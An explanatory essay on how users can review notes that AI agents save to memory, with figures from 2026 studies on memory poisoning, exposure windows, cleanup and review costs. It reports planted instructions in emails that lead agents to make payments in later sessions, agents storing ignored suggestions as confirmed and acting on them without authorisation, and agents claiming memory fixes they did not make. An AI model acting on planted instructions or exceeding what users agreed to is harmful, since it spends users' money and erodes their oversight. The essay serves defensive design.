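She also needs the words or event the note came from. *Memory Is a Derivation* (Liu and Zhao, 2026), a study of 400 memories that language models wrote from long conversations, gives the example "The user moved to Boston because of the new job", which needs evidence for the move, the job, and the connection between them. Likewise, the Friday conversation supports "skipped the tests" but not "prefers".

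Each entry should link to the full conversation, because a short quotation isn't always enough. When the passages cited for a memory didn't support it, a search of the earlier conversation found support in nearly 60% of cases. A quotation can also mislead by starting too late. "Skip the tests and deploy now" seems to confirm the Friday note, but the sentence before it, about the broken checkout, shows that this was an exception.

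Between 17% and 21% of the memories remained unsupported even after the wider search. When Liu and Zhao had three language models decide which memories to keep, they let through 59% to 89% of the unsupported ones, depending on the model and method. An automatic check can help sort the list but isn't good enough to replace the reader.

The entry should also say whether the user stated the information or the agent inferred it. In the ChatGPT data, no explicit request from the user preceded 96% of the memories. Dash and colleagues had a language model rate how well each memory followed from what the user had written:

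| How the memory relates to the user's words | Share of memories |
|---|---|
| Directly stated or paraphrased | 77% |
| Logically inferred | 14% |
| Weakly supported | 5% |
| Not supported | 4% |

One user asked for "bands like Nirvana", and ChatGPT stored "User likes Nirvana", which is a reasonable guess but not something the user said. Some notes got low ratings because their information came from uploaded files, which the rating model didn't see. At these rates, about one note in a digest of ten would have weak or no support.

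*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of research on tracing what agents do, recommends distinguishing raw observations, extracted facts, inferred memories and revised memories. A digest can use simpler labels, such as "stated", "inferred" and "read from a file". The program shouldn't rely entirely on the agent for the label, because an agent that mistakes an exception for a habit may also label the habit "stated". The program can at least check that the quoted words appear in the user's messages.

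If a note replaces or removes an older one, the digest should show the old text beside the new, with the differences marked. Otherwise the developer could approve the Friday note without knowing that it deletes her rule about running the full test suite.

For live writes, the entry should also show how many sessions have loaded or retrieved the note. If the count is zero, rejecting the note is enough. If it is higher, the reviewer may also need to check what the agent did in those sessions, although the count doesn't prove that the note influenced anything.

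### How memorywire describes a review

A builder doesn't have to invent all these fields. Munirathinam (2026), in *memorywire*, proposes a common message format for different memory systems, with working software. When a write needs approval, the program stores it in a hidden state where the agent's searches can't find it. It then sends the reviewer a request with these parts:

- the operation, which can add a memory, delete one or merge several
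- the agent's identifier
- the original request, including the exact text
- a diff, which marks how the store would change
- optionally, a reason for the change

The reply records the decision, the reviewer, the time and an optional reason. On the review screen, the reviewer can also merge the new note with an existing one, or delete an older note that the new one makes obsolete. These options suit a digest because a yes or no alone can't resolve a duplicate.

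The diff shows what a note replaces, but other fields are less complete. The source is optional, and no standard field separates what a user stated from what the agent inferred. The confidence score defaults to 1.0, the maximum, so a note can look certain only because the agent left the score out. Only two of the five supported storage systems track whether the agent has retrieved a memory. A builder who adopts the format should require a source and add a "stated or inferred" label. Munirathinam tested the software but not how well people review with it.

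The digest should put the user's own words first and show the agent's optional reason only on request, because the reason could sway the reviewer. In about 15% of the Cisco reviews, the programmers had added explanatory comments for the reviewer, who then found very few defects. Either the programmers had caught their own mistakes while writing the comments, or the comments had stopped reviewers from thinking for themselves. AgileConnection reports that a closer look at 300 of these reviews favoured the first explanation. An agent's reason could still have the second effect, since one like "User asked to skip tests, which suggests a preference for speed" gives a hurried reader an excuse to agree.

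### How people use memory controls

These fields only help users who find them. *What should AI forget?* (Xu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) begins with a survey of 146 people who had wanted an AI to forget something they had told it. Some had struggled to search long lists of memories or find the delete button, and others couldn't tell whether the information was really gone.

The researchers then asked 15 people to try two versions of a chat assistant. One let them inspect and delete memories afterwards. The other also let them set rules by choosing categories, such as health or finances. The program then kept any conversation that touched on those categories out of memory and showed a banner explaining why. In both versions, participants had to send a prepared message and imagine that they didn't want the assistant to remember it.

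In the version without rules, only 3 of the 15 found the memory screen. Seven asked the assistant to forget instead, and two deleted the conversation. Although the study was small, this is strong evidence against leaving a list in the settings and expecting people to find it.

With the rules, the median rating for understanding the assistant's memory rose from 3.5 to 4.5. Median mental effort fell from 4 to 3 on a nine-point scale. That difference wasn't statistically significant, but with only 15 participants, the study could easily have missed a real reduction. Participants had less to clean up, but they had more to set up and had to decide when to override a rule.

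The rules version protected private information rather than catching false notes, and it wasn't a digest. The Friday note would have passed, because it fits none of the study's 15 sensitive categories. Such rules could still shorten a digest by keeping out notes that the user would never want. The banner's success also suggests that a digest should explain each decision where the user makes it. After the user rejects a note, the digest should confirm what happened, for example "Deleted. New sessions won't load this note." One participant complained of getting no confirmation after deleting information by hand, even on a second attempt.

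### The "approve all" button

Hermes users can approve every pending note with the word "all". This saves seven keypresses for someone who has read a list of eight notes, but it saves the most effort for people who approve the list without reading it, because they skip the whole review.

Removing the button wouldn't make them read, though. They could press "approve" eight times, or stop opening the digest.

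A sensible compromise is to limit what the "approve all" button covers. It should leave out notes that the agent inferred, notes that replace or delete something, and possible duplicates. It should also leave out notes based on web pages, emails and other outside material, which someone may have written to influence the agent. The user decides on those individually and can then approve the rest together. The log should record that last group as bulk approvals, so that nobody later counts them as evidence of careful reading.

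Rahman and colleagues suggest marking which files a code reviewer has dealt with, and a digest could do the same for notes. The digest should mark a note only after the user has decided on it, since the user may scroll past a note without reading it.

The memorywire review screen has an optional feature that goes further than an "approve all" button. If a reviewer always approves a certain kind of note, the program can start allowing that kind automatically after a set number of approvals. Suppose the number is ten and 5 notes in 100 are bad. Ten notes in a row will all be good about 60% of the time, so even a careful reviewer's ten approvals are weak evidence that the next note is safe. A reviewer who approves everything unread will always reach ten. Munirathinam's design logs each automatic decision so someone can check it later, but a builder should at least exclude inferred notes from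 this feature.

### A sample digest

Suppose the developer's agent uses live writes. She had one session each morning and afternoon on Thursday and Friday, and an unattended job ran on Saturday. On Monday she opens this digest. The last column shows how many later sessions loaded each note.

| | Note | Source | Basis | Change | Loaded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| | **Testing** | | | | |
| 1 | User prefers to deploy without running tests | You, Fri 4:40 pm: "The checkout is down. Skip the tests and deploy now." | Inferred | Replaces "Always run the full test suite before a release" | 1 |
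| 2 | Run the checkout tests after every change to payment code | You, Thu 2:20 pm: "From now on, run the checkout tests whenever payment code changes." | Stated | New | 3 |
| 3 | The full test suite takes about 20 minutes | Test log, Fri 9:50 am | Read from a file | New | 2 |
| | **Replies** | | | | |
| 4 | User doesn't want explanations of code changes | You, Fri 4:43 pm: "No explanation, just fix it." | Inferred | New | 1 |
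| 5 | User wants replies under 200 words | You, Thu 10:15 am: "Keep replies under 200 words." | Stated | Replaces "User wants short replies" | 4 |
| | **Project** | | | | |
| 6 | The staging database is called shop_staging | Settings file, Thu 11:02 am | Read from a file | New | 4 |
| 7 | shop_staging is the name of the staging database | Settings file, Fri 9:30 am | Read from a file | Possible duplicate of 6 | 2 |
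| 8 | Payment errors go to payments.log | Log file, Fri 4:25 pm | Read from a file | New | 1 |

The Friday note comes first because the agent inferred it and it replaces an older rule. The developer sees the rule she is about to lose, and the quotation reminds her that the checkout was down. Note 2, which she had stated herself the day before, contradicts the Friday note.

The agent wrote note 4 three minutes after the Friday note and made the same mistake, treating something she said in an emergency as a habit. Note 4 might have seemed harmless by itself, but when she reads it next to the Friday note, she can see that the agent misread the whole afternoon.

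She rejects notes 1 and 4, and the program restores the old rule about the full test suite in the same step. She could instead change note 1 to "Ask before skipping tests". She approves note 5, merges notes 6 and 7, and approves notes 2, 3 and 8 together. She makes five decisions for eight notes. At 13 to 22 seconds a note, the review takes about two to three minutes. The last column shows that Saturday's job ran with the Friday note, so she should check what the job did.

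This example is easier than many real ones. If she had never written down a rule about tests, nothing in the list would contradict the note. She would have only the quotation and the word "Inferred" to warn her, and she might approve the note if she skimmed.

A builder can find out which fields help by planting test notes in versions of the digest with and without a given field, such as the source. If reviewers catch 14% of the planted notes without the source and 28% with it, each version needs about 130 planted notes for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level.

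## Measuring what unreviewed memories do, and undoing those rejected late

The exposure window is better measured in sessions than in hours, because a live write can't do anything while no session is running. In the sample digest, the developer rejected the Friday note about 64 hours after her agent wrote it, but only one session, Saturday's unattended job, had loaded it by then. If the agent had written it at nine on a busy Tuesday morning, five more sessions might have loaded it by evening.

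### Counting exposed sessions

For an agent that loads its notes at the start of each session, the exposure window is the number of sessions that start after the agent writes a note and before the user reviews it. If the user always reviews new notes before starting another session, that number is close to zero, though a scheduled job can still start a session before she reviews them.

Suppose a user runs six sessions a day, one after the other, and reads a digest after the last one. Five later sessions load a note from the first session, four load a note from the second, and none load a note from the sixth. If the agent is equally likely to write a note in any of them, the average is

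(5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 + 0) ÷ 6 = 2.5 later sessions

With n sessions between digests, the average is (n − 1) ÷ 2. The table applies this to someone who runs six sessions a day, five days a week.

| When the user reviews | Sessions between digests | Average exposure window |
|---|---|---|
| After every session | 1 | 0 sessions |
| Three times a day | 2 | 0.5 sessions |
| Once a day | 6 | 2.5 sessions |
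| Every second day | 12 | 5.5 sessions |
| Once a week | 30 | 14.5 sessions |

These figures assume she opens every digest. Each daily digest she skips adds six sessions. If she skips a third of them at random, a note waits an extra half day on average, which adds three sessions and raises the once-a-day figure from 2.5 to 5.5.

Some users run several agents at once. If three agents share a memory and each runs six sessions a day, starting at the same times, an average of 3 × 2.5 = 7.5 later sessions can read a note. If the agents search their memory while they work, the three sessions already running, including the one that wrote the note, can find it too, which raises the average to up to 10.5. Parallel sessions also make it harder to review notes in time, because another agent may start a session while the user is still reading the digest.

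Rejecting a note doesn't always stop it from affecting the agent. Hermes deletes the note from its file at once, but a session that has already loaded the note normally keeps it in the prompt. In a Telegram chat that stays open for weeks, the agent could keep using a note long after the user rejected it, unless she resets the chat.

### How often a planted instruction takes effect

The exposure window is an upper limit on how many sessions a note can affect before review. To estimate the actual number, a builder also needs to know how often the agent acts on the note. The most direct measurements come from security research, where the bad note is an instruction that an attacker hid in something the agent reads, such as an email.

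*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gave an agent a series of everyday tasks, such as creating a calendar event from some emails, each in a separate session. The agent received relevant memories before each session, and the memory system stored a record of the session afterwards. In the first session, one of the results the agent read contained an attacker's instruction, for example to transfer $10 to a certain account. The attacker did nothing more, so the instruction could reach later sessions only through memory.

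The researchers ran 93 of these series, with 3 to 35 sessions each, on five open-source memory systems. They counted the later sessions in which the agent received at least part of the instruction from memory, and those in which it did what the attacker wanted. The table shows the results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. The last column multiplies the share of affected sessions by 2.5, the average exposure window with one digest a day.

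| Memory system | What it stores | Later sessions that retrieved the instruction | Later sessions affected | Affected sessions before a daily digest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | Linked notes on whole sessions | 90% | 21.0% | 0.53 |
| Memora | Facts linked to the original sessions | 86% | 20.4% | 0.51 |
| Letta | A core text that is always loaded, plus searchable archives | 65% | 15.3% | 0.38 |
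| Mem0 | Short facts taken from each session | 57% | 7.9% | 0.20 |
| Graphiti | A network of facts about people and things | 33% | 7.8% | 0.19 |

So at the highest rate, a planted instruction affects about 0.5 sessions before a once-a-day digest. This is an average, and individual cases differ widely. With Letta, only 17% of the series had a later session in which the agent carried out the instruction, yet 15% of all later sessions were affected. Most instructions therefore had no effect, and the few that did must have affected a large share of the sessions that followed.

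Graphiti stored at least part of the instruction in 98% of the series but retrieved it in only a third of later sessions. In one series the researchers inspected, Graphiti had kept the whole instruction in its record of the session, but its search returned only short facts that didn't include it.

The 21% is a high-end figure because the memory was empty when each series began. In another experiment, Yang and colleagues mixed tasks from different areas, such as banking and travel, and started with about 50 ordinary conversations in memory. Between 0% and 5.3% of sessions were affected, even though the instructions were more persuasive than those in the table. With the same mixed tasks and an empty memory, the share was between 2.7% and 14.3%. Other memories seem to displace the instruction from the search results, so a new user whose agent has stored little may be at greater risk than someone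 who has used it for a year.

For an agent that loads all its notes instead of searching for them, the more relevant figure is how often the agent acted on the instruction once it had retrieved it, which was 14% to 24% of the time. Over 2.5 sessions, that is 0.35 to 0.6 affected sessions. This may be an overestimate, because a search tends to return a note when it suits the task, while Hermes loads it for every task.

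No review of the agent's memory would prevent the first harm. In 21% to 25% of the series, the agent read the instruction and carried it out in the same session.

A later task that gives the agent a reason to use the note makes harm much more likely. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 combinations of agent program, memory system and model on 310 cases, each with a planted instruction and a related later task. When the instruction had reached the agent's memory, the later task led to the intended harm in 59.6% of cases on average. For Hermes with its own memory files, the figure ranged from 59% to 73%, depending on the model.

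A builder can therefore split the estimate into three factors:

affected sessions = exposed sessions × share of them related to the note × share of those in which the agent acts on it

Suppose a third of the developer's sessions end in a deployment. With one digest a day and a 60% chance that the agent acts on the note when it is relevant, a note like Friday's would affect 2.5 × 1/3 × 0.6 = 0.5 sessions before she reviewed it. If every session ended in a deployment, it would affect 1.5.

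One example in *MemSecBench* closely resembles the Friday note. A supplier's document describes a temporary payment procedure, valid until June 30. The agent stores the payment details without the expiry date, and in July it sends a payment to the wrong account. In the example, an attacker wrote the document, but an honest supplier's document could cause the same mistake.

### What ordinary mistakes do

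Most bad notes probably come from agents' mistakes rather than from attackers. Agents misunderstand what the user has agreed to, and they store claims they should have questioned. Two experiments in 2026 measured how such notes affect later sessions, and both included Hermes.

*Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses 160 scenarios in which an agent suggests a standing arrangement, such as declining sales pitches from now on without asking the user. Each scenario has five versions, for a total of 800 tests. The user accepts the suggestion in one version, ignores it and talks about something else in another, and accepts it only for certain situations in a third.

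In a later session, a sales pitch arrived. An agent that understood the earlier conversation would decline the pitch if the user had accepted the arrangement, and ask first if the user had ignored the arrangement. Hermes got both versions right in 21% of scenarios with one model and 17% with another. OpenJarvis, another personal agent, got both right in 13% and 6%.

The agents' stored notes help explain this. The two agents recorded 86% to 100% of the ignored suggestions they stored as confirmed information or as facts about the user. Turning memory on raised the share of ignored suggestions that the agents carried out by 4 to 14 percentage points. Over 2.5 sessions that each contain a matching request, that would add 0.1 to 0.35 unauthorised actions per ignored suggestion. The real number will usually be lower, since few users have a matching request in every session.

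In a collection of real chatbot conversations, the researchers found that users didn't take up 24.3% of the assistant's proposals and accepted another 41.3% only implicitly. Implicit acceptance leaves even a careful reader unsure whether the user agreed to a lasting arrangement.

A digest that labels entries only as "stated", "inferred" or "read from a file" has no good label for these notes. A fourth label, such as "suggested by the agent, no reply", would warn the reader that the idea didn't come from her, and could also help the agent. When the researchers told the model how the user had responded to each suggestion, the share of scenarios in which it got both versions right rose from 9% to 34% with one model and from 7% to 41% with another. One of the two other models stayed near zero.

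The second experiment concerned flattery, the tendency of language models to agree with users. An agent with a memory can carry that agreement into later sessions. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,600 tasks, sixteen models and two agent programs, Hermes and OpenClaw. In one task, a user insisted that throwing belongings away is never right and wanted to keep everything under a method called "Sentimental Archiving". The agent saved this as a preference. In a new session, the user asked for a decluttering guide for a client without mentioning the method, and the agent told the client to use it to catalogue every item.

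Each task had a first chat of five turns and a follow-up chat of three neutral questions. The researchers cleared the conversation in between, so the second chat could draw only on saved notes. They measured how often the follow-up answers still relied on the user's claim.

| | Agent had saved the claim | Agent had not saved the claim |
|---|---|---|
| All sixteen models | 68.1% | 35.6% |
| Newest model in each of four families | 40.8% | 16.8% |

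An agent can side with a claim without remembering it, so the right-hand column isn't zero. The difference between the columns is a better estimate of what the memory adds, about 32 percentage points for all models and 24 for the newest. The agents chose which claims to save and may have saved the ones they found most convincing. But among runs of the same task, those with a saved claim still failed 28.4 points more often than those without one.

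The claim could usually affect the answers to the follow-up questions. Over 2.5 sessions with such questions, a saved claim would affect about 0.6 to 0.8 additional sessions. That is slightly more than the estimate for a planted instruction, although a one-sided answer usually does less damage than an unauthorised payment.

In 38.8% of runs, the agent saved the claim with more authority than the user had, and in 25% the note no longer showed that the claim came from the user. The Friday note contains the same kind of mistake.

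Saved claims also affected work on other subjects. When the follow-up chat was about a different subject, the failure rate was 43.4% with a saved claim and 17.8% without one. A builder who counts only sessions on a claim's own subject will miss some of its effects.

To measure the effect of a real note, a builder can run the same tasks in a test environment with and without the note in memory. If the agent makes a particular mistake in 41% of runs with the note and 17% without it, a little over 50 runs of each kind give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. Running the tasks only with the note would make it look more harmful than it is, because the agent would have made some of those mistakes anyway.

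### A few entries get most of the use

An average of 2.5 exposed sessions also doesn't show how exposure varies between notes. A system that searches its memory may retrieve some notes repeatedly and others never.

For *Where the Evidence Lives*, Ikeda and Ishikawa (2026) ran a companion chatbot called Lita for about a month with nine colleagues and a pilot account. Lita stored 253 facts about its users and retrieved 214 of them (85%) once or not at all. It retrieved the other 39 more than once, up to fourteen times.

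This suggests exposure comes mostly from a small part of the memory. The evidence is limited because most participants' sessions with Lita lasted less than five minutes, whereas a coding agent that works all day would search its memory far more often. The study also doesn't show whether the most-used facts were more or less accurate than the rest.

If other products show the same pattern, a builder could ask for a review before the agent uses a live note a second time. For Lita, that would have meant 39 reviews instead of 253, or about 4 per account in a month instead of 25. The agent could still use each note once without review, which is acceptable for a favourite band but not for a rule about deployments. Notes that could cause serious harm on first use still need to be reviewed beforehand.

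The builder has to record which notes the agent receives, because the design may not work as intended. Lita had another memory for observations about itself, and was supposed to load the eight best-supported entries into every prompt. The program looked for related entries by splitting sentences at the spaces, but the entries were in Japanese, which doesn't put spaces between words. It never found a match, so no entry gained support, and the program loaded the eight oldest surviving entries instead. Participants couldn't see this from their conversations, and the researchers found it only by checking the logs and the code.

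### How a rejected note lives on

By the time a user rejects a live note, the agent may already have written derived entries, which are later memories that copy or build on it. *Forget the Lineage* (2026) describes how this happens in systems such as Mem0. When new messages arrive, the program finds related memories and passes both to a language model. The model then writes new memories and may repeat a mistake from the old ones.

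An agent can also create a derived entry by acting on a bad note. For example, if it skips the tests because of the Friday note, the memory system stores a record of a deployment without tests. The record is accurate, but in a later session the agent may take it as evidence of how the team works.

Yang and colleagues measured how often derived entries carried the planted instruction into later sessions. The percentages below refer to the sessions that retrieved the instruction.

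| Memory system | Only the original entries | Original and derived entries | Only derived entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 60.3% | 31.7% | 8.0% |
| Memora | 62.4% | 31.1% | 6.6% |
| Letta | 77.3% | 21.0% | 1.7% |
| Mem0 | 78.1% | 21.0% | 0.9% |
| Graphiti | 81.9% | 12.7% | 5.5% |

Derived entries therefore appeared in about 18% to 40% of these sessions. If someone had deleted only the original entry just before a session where a derived one appeared, the agent would still have received the instruction.

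A daily digest should run into this problem less often, because derived entries take time to build up and many of the test series were much longer than 2.5 sessions. But the researchers kept retrieved memories out of the records they passed to the memory system, so that it wouldn't copy old notes into new ones. A product that doesn't do this could produce more derived entries.

Summaries cause similar trouble. In a test described in *AfterDeleteBench* (2026), the program deletes a piece of information from the memory but leaves an earlier summary of it, and a model can recover the information from that summary. *Forget the Lineage* reports that version 2.2.1 of Mem0 also keeps the text of a deleted memory, by writing it into a history table. That is a privacy problem even if the agent never reads the table, but the builder can also search the table when looking for copies of a wrong note.

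Looking for suspicious wording isn't enough to find bad entries. Munirathinam planted 30 bad entries in a memory and compared ways of cleaning it up. Doing nothing or wiping the whole memory scored 0, and a perfect repair scored 1. Filters for hidden instructions and leaked passwords scored 0.036. The most effective method used each entry's recorded origin.

The most reliable way to find derived entries is to record their connections when the agent writes them. *PACMI* (2026) gives an example in which evidence supports a memory, the memory supports a claim, and a decision relies on the claim. The memory becomes outdated when the agent learns that a hotel is sold out. If the program has stored each link, it can trace everything that depends on that memory.

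*MEMOREPAIR* (2026) proposes a way to repair a chain of memories derived from a bad entry. According to *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agent memory, the program first withdraws the whole chain, then restores only the repaired entries that pass a check. The survey adds that this requires a record of which entries were derived from which. A system that has condensed many entries into a short summary may have destroyed that record.

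### Leaving the repair to the agent

A user might ask the agent to correct its memory. *MemSecBench* tested this on the cases in which a planted instruction had reached the memory. Without being told which entry was bad, the agent received a neutral request to check its memory against trusted files, delete or correct anything unsafe, and keep the rest.

| Result | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Bad content gone, all required good memories kept | 56.1% |
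| Bad content gone, at least one good memory lost | 30.2% |
| Bad content still there, good memories kept | 6.4% |
| Bad content still there, at least one good memory lost | 7.3% |

The agents removed the bad content in 86.3% of cases but often damaged something else in the process. Checking only whether the bad content was gone would therefore greatly overestimate how well the repair worked.

The success rate for a full repair also varied widely. A-MEM had both the highest rate, 93.3% with OpenClaw and GPT-5.5, and the lowest, 21.2% with Hermes and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Hermes had a rate of 37% to 51% with its own memory files. A builder therefore can't choose a memory system based on its results with a different agent.

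A user who rejects an entry in a digest has already done the hardest part of removing a bad note, which is finding it. Her rejection identifies the exact text, so the program should delete that entry itself rather than ask the agent to do it. This avoids both a failed deletion and accidental damage to other entries.

Correcting the agent in conversation is less dependable. Mao and colleagues tried it with one model, MiniMax-M3. After the user spent two turns asking the agent to correct or delete the saved note, about 75% of the saved claims were still in memory. But the agent's follow-up answers relied on those claims less often, about as rarely as in runs where it had saved nothing. Perhaps it had added a correction next to some of them. The improvement was smaller when the user took back the claim without mentioning the notes. Users therefore can't treat an agent's statement that it has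 updated its memory as proof that the old text is gone.

Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop knowledge base updates* explains how to build an agent that asks for approval before it saves a document and lets the user reverse the save later. The reversal only deletes that document. It does not change a second document the agent has already based on the first, or recall an email the agent has sent because of it.

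### Cleaning up after a late rejection

A late rejection should therefore start a short clean-up. The program can do most of the clean-up if it has recorded which notes each session received, which session wrote each note, and what the agent did.

1. **Remove the entry.** The program deletes the rejected text, restores any entry that it replaced, and lists the sessions that are still running with the old text so that the user can restart them.
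2. **Find its derived entries.** The program collects every note written or changed in a session that had received the rejected one, withholds those notes from the agent, and shows them to the user. If it finds a derived entry, it repeats the search for that entry, until it finds no more.
3. **List the sessions that used it.** The list includes sessions that received only a derived entry. For an agent that searches its memory, it should separate the sessions that retrieved the note from those that could have done so but didn't.
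4. **Check actions already taken.** The user starts with actions that are hard to reverse or that affect other people, such as payments, messages, deleted files and releases to customers.

The second step is deliberately broad because, for an agent that loads all its notes, any note from an exposed session could be a derived entry, even if it shares no words with the original. The number of candidates stays manageable if the review comes soon. With 2.5 exposed sessions and two notes per session, there are about five candidates, which the user can read in one to two minutes at 13 to 22 seconds each. After a week without a review, there would be about 29, and reading them would take six to eleven minutes.

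If the agent has merged the bad note into a summary, there may be no separate entry to delete. The program can restore a version of the memory from before the merge, remove the bad note, and create the summary again. This works only if the program keeps old versions, and the user will have to review any good notes the agent has added since the merge.

For the fourth step, the user doesn't need to prove that the note caused an action. The figures for claims agents never saved show that they make some of the same mistakes without a bad note. If a release went out without tests, the developer needs to test it even if the note wasn't the reason.

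On Monday, the program deletes the Friday note and restores the rule "Always run the full test suite before a release". It finds one exposed session, Saturday's job, which stored no notes. Suppose the log shows that this job updated a software library and deployed the shop without running the tests. The developer then runs the full suite on the current version, which takes 20 minutes and also covers Friday's emergency fix. If the tests fail, she can go back to the last version that passed them. She should also check the files that the job changed, because it may have removed the tests from the deployment script, and deleting the note wouldn't put them back.

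Suppose instead she skips the digest on Monday and opens it on Wednesday morning. By then, five sessions have loaded the note: Saturday's job, two on Monday and two on Tuesday. Saturday's job stored no notes. At two notes per session, the other four give her about eight entries to read that may derive from the original note, which takes two to three minutes.

One of them is "Deployments take about two minutes". The agent measured two minutes only because it had skipped the tests, and the full suite alone takes 20 minutes. A later session might think a proper deployment has frozen and stop it after five minutes. Nothing about the note looks wrong, and a search for "tests" would miss it because it doesn't mention them. The program includes the note because Monday afternoon's session, which wrote it, had already loaded the Friday note.

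She deletes the memory, then checks what the agent did. Running the full test suite shows her whether the shop works now, but not whether Monday's version charged customers the wrong amount, so she also has to check the payments since Saturday.

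## Choosing between prompts, digests and a mixture

An approval prompt on Friday afternoon could have spared the developer the whole clean-up, but only if she had rejected the note in the middle of an emergency. A digest of live writes wouldn't have interrupted her, but it would have let the agent use the note until she reviewed it. To compare the two, a builder has to measure interruptions and bad notes in the same unit, and seconds of the user's time work for most purposes.

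### Adding up the costs

Suppose an agent makes n memory writes in a session, and a share f of them are bad. The user reviews them either one at a time through prompts or together in one later digest of live writes. The comparison needs six more quantities:

- **s** is the overhead of one prompt.
- **F** is the overhead of opening a digest and getting back to work afterwards.
- **dp** is the catch rate with prompts.
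- **db** is the catch rate with a digest.
- **E** is the average harm a bad note does before the digest, if it is in memory.
- **H** is the average harm it does after the digest, if it is still there.

The calculation assumes that reading takes equally long in both designs and leaves it out.

With prompts, the user pays s for every write. A bad note she rejects does no harm, and one she approves does harm both before and after the time when a digest would have arrived:

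cost of prompts = n·s + n·f·(1 − dp)·(E + H)

With a digest of live writes, she pays F once. All the bad notes can do harm until she reviews them, and the ones she misses continue to do harm afterwards:

cost of a live digest = F + n·f·E + n·f·(1 − db)·H

The digest wins when prompts cost more. Both formulas include the early harm from notes that the user would approve at a prompt, n·f·(1 − dp)·E, so it cancels out. Moving the H terms to the left gives the rule:

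**n·s + n·f·(db − dp)·H > F + n·f·dp·E**

The left side is the interruptions the digest avoids, plus the later harm it prevents if people catch more bad notes in a digest than in prompts. The right side is the effort of opening the digest, plus the early harm that prompts would have prevented.

Early exposure to bad notes is a disadvantage of a live digest only for notes that users would have caught at prompts. If users catch 14 of 100 bad notes at prompts, the other 86 enter memory just as early as they would with a live digest. Users who read prompts less carefully therefore lose less by waiting for a digest.

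### The comparison in seconds

The inputs below are illustrative, and a builder should replace them with measurements.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| n | 20 writes | Invented, for a busy session |
| f | 2% | Invented |
| s | 10 s | Slightly above the earlier estimate of 2 to 9 s |
| F | 60 s | Invented, and deliberately high |
| dp | 0.14 or 0.8 | 0.14 is borrowed from Anthropic's test of command prompts, and 0.8 is invented |
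| db | Same as dp | No measurement exists |
| E | 600 s or 28,800 s | Invented: ten minutes or eight hours |

E would be 600 seconds if a bad note affected an average of 0.5 sessions before the digest and the user lost 20 minutes to each affected session. That average is the highest rate Yang and colleagues found for planted instructions.

| Catch rate | E | Digest saves | Digest adds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
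| 0.14 | 600 s | 200 s | 94 s | Digest wins by about 106 s |
| 0.8 | 600 s | 200 s | 252 s | Prompts win by 52 s |
| 0.14 | 28,800 s | 200 s | 1,673 s | Prompts win by about 1,473 s |

If the other inputs stay as they are in the first row, prompts become the better choice when users catch more than 58% of bad notes, when E exceeds 2,500 seconds (about 42 minutes), or when more than 8.3% of notes are bad.

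The evidence on catch rates falls on both sides of 58%. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* describes a game in which people missed about a third of the threats over 40,000 plays. At a catch rate of 67%, prompts would win by 21 seconds. But the players were looking for threats, and some of the game's prompts were controversial because they lacked context. If only 2% of notes are bad, the lower catch rate is the safer assumption, because people miss more of what is rare. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* gives 2% as an example of a rate low enough to have this effect.

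The digest's lead of 106 seconds depends heavily on the assumptions. It shrinks to 6 seconds if the overhead per prompt is 5 seconds, the starting value suggested earlier, or to 46 seconds if the builder instead splits the 20 notes into two digests of ten. Assuming equal reading time also favours the digest, because including a 20-word quotation with each note would add about 5 seconds of reading per note, or 100 seconds for all 20.

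The quotations can save as much time as they take to read if they help people catch more bad notes. Suppose a bad note that stays in memory after the digest wastes an hour, so H is 3,600 seconds. With 0.4 bad notes per session, the digest saves 144 seconds a session for every 10 percentage points its catch rate is above that of prompts, so a 7-point lead would make up for the extra reading. But if the user leaves half of the digests unopened, the catch rate falls from 14% to 7%, which wastes about 100 seconds a session.

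The digest saves less when the agent writes little. With the inputs in the first row, the digest is better only if there are at least eight writes, and with five, prompts are better by 18 seconds. The digest does better if the agent loads notes only at the start of a session and the user reviews them before starting another. E is then close to zero, and the digest is better whenever n·s exceeds F.

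These figures obscure a weakness in each design. Users can switch prompts off, as many do with command prompts, and then every write is live and unreviewed. A live digest may arrive after the agent has sent a payment or released broken code. Averaging that harm in seconds makes a rare disaster look like a small, regular delay.

### Holding every note until the digest

With a digest of staged writes, a bad note can't do any harm before the review, so E disappears. But the good notes arrive late too. If L is the average cost of having to do without a good note until the digest, then

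cost of a staged digest = F + n·f·(1 − db)·H + n·(1 − f)·L

Staging is better than a live digest when f·E is greater than (1 − f)·L, where f is the fraction of notes that are bad, E is the time a bad note wastes, and L is the time wasted when a good note is missing. If 2% of notes are bad, E has to be more than 49 times L. With an E of 600 seconds, staging is better if a missing good note wastes less than about 12 seconds.

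To estimate L, a builder can multiply the number of sessions before the digest by the share of them that need the note and by the time the user takes to repeat the information. If there are 2.5 sessions, a fifth of them need the note, and repeating the information takes 10 seconds, L is 5 seconds. If four-fifths need the note, L is 20 seconds. The table leaves out H, which is the same for every design when the catch rates are equal.

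| Catch rate and E | Prompts | Live digest | Staged digest, L = 5 s | Staged digest, L = 20 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14, 600 s | 406 s | **300 s** | **158 s** | 452 s |
| 0.8, 600 s | **248 s** | 300 s | **158 s** | 452 s |
| 0.14, 28,800 s | 10,107 s | 11,580 s | **158 s** | **452 s** |

Bold marks the design with the lowest figure for each value of L. Staging beats both alternatives when L is below about 12 seconds in the first case, 10 in the second, and 513 in the third. In the third case, prompts beat a live digest but still let through 86% of the early harm, so the figure for staging is far lower than both.

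L can be higher than the time needed to repeat an instruction, because the user may not notice that a note is missing until the agent has done the work wrong. Blockchain.News' *GitHub Copilot Gains Cross-Agent Memory System in Public Preview* reports a randomised test in which developers merged 90% of the Copilot agent's proposed code changes when it had memories and 83% when it didn't. If each failed proposal wastes ten minutes, working without memories wastes an average of 42 extra seconds per proposal. Staging delays only the newest notes, so it should waste less time than that.

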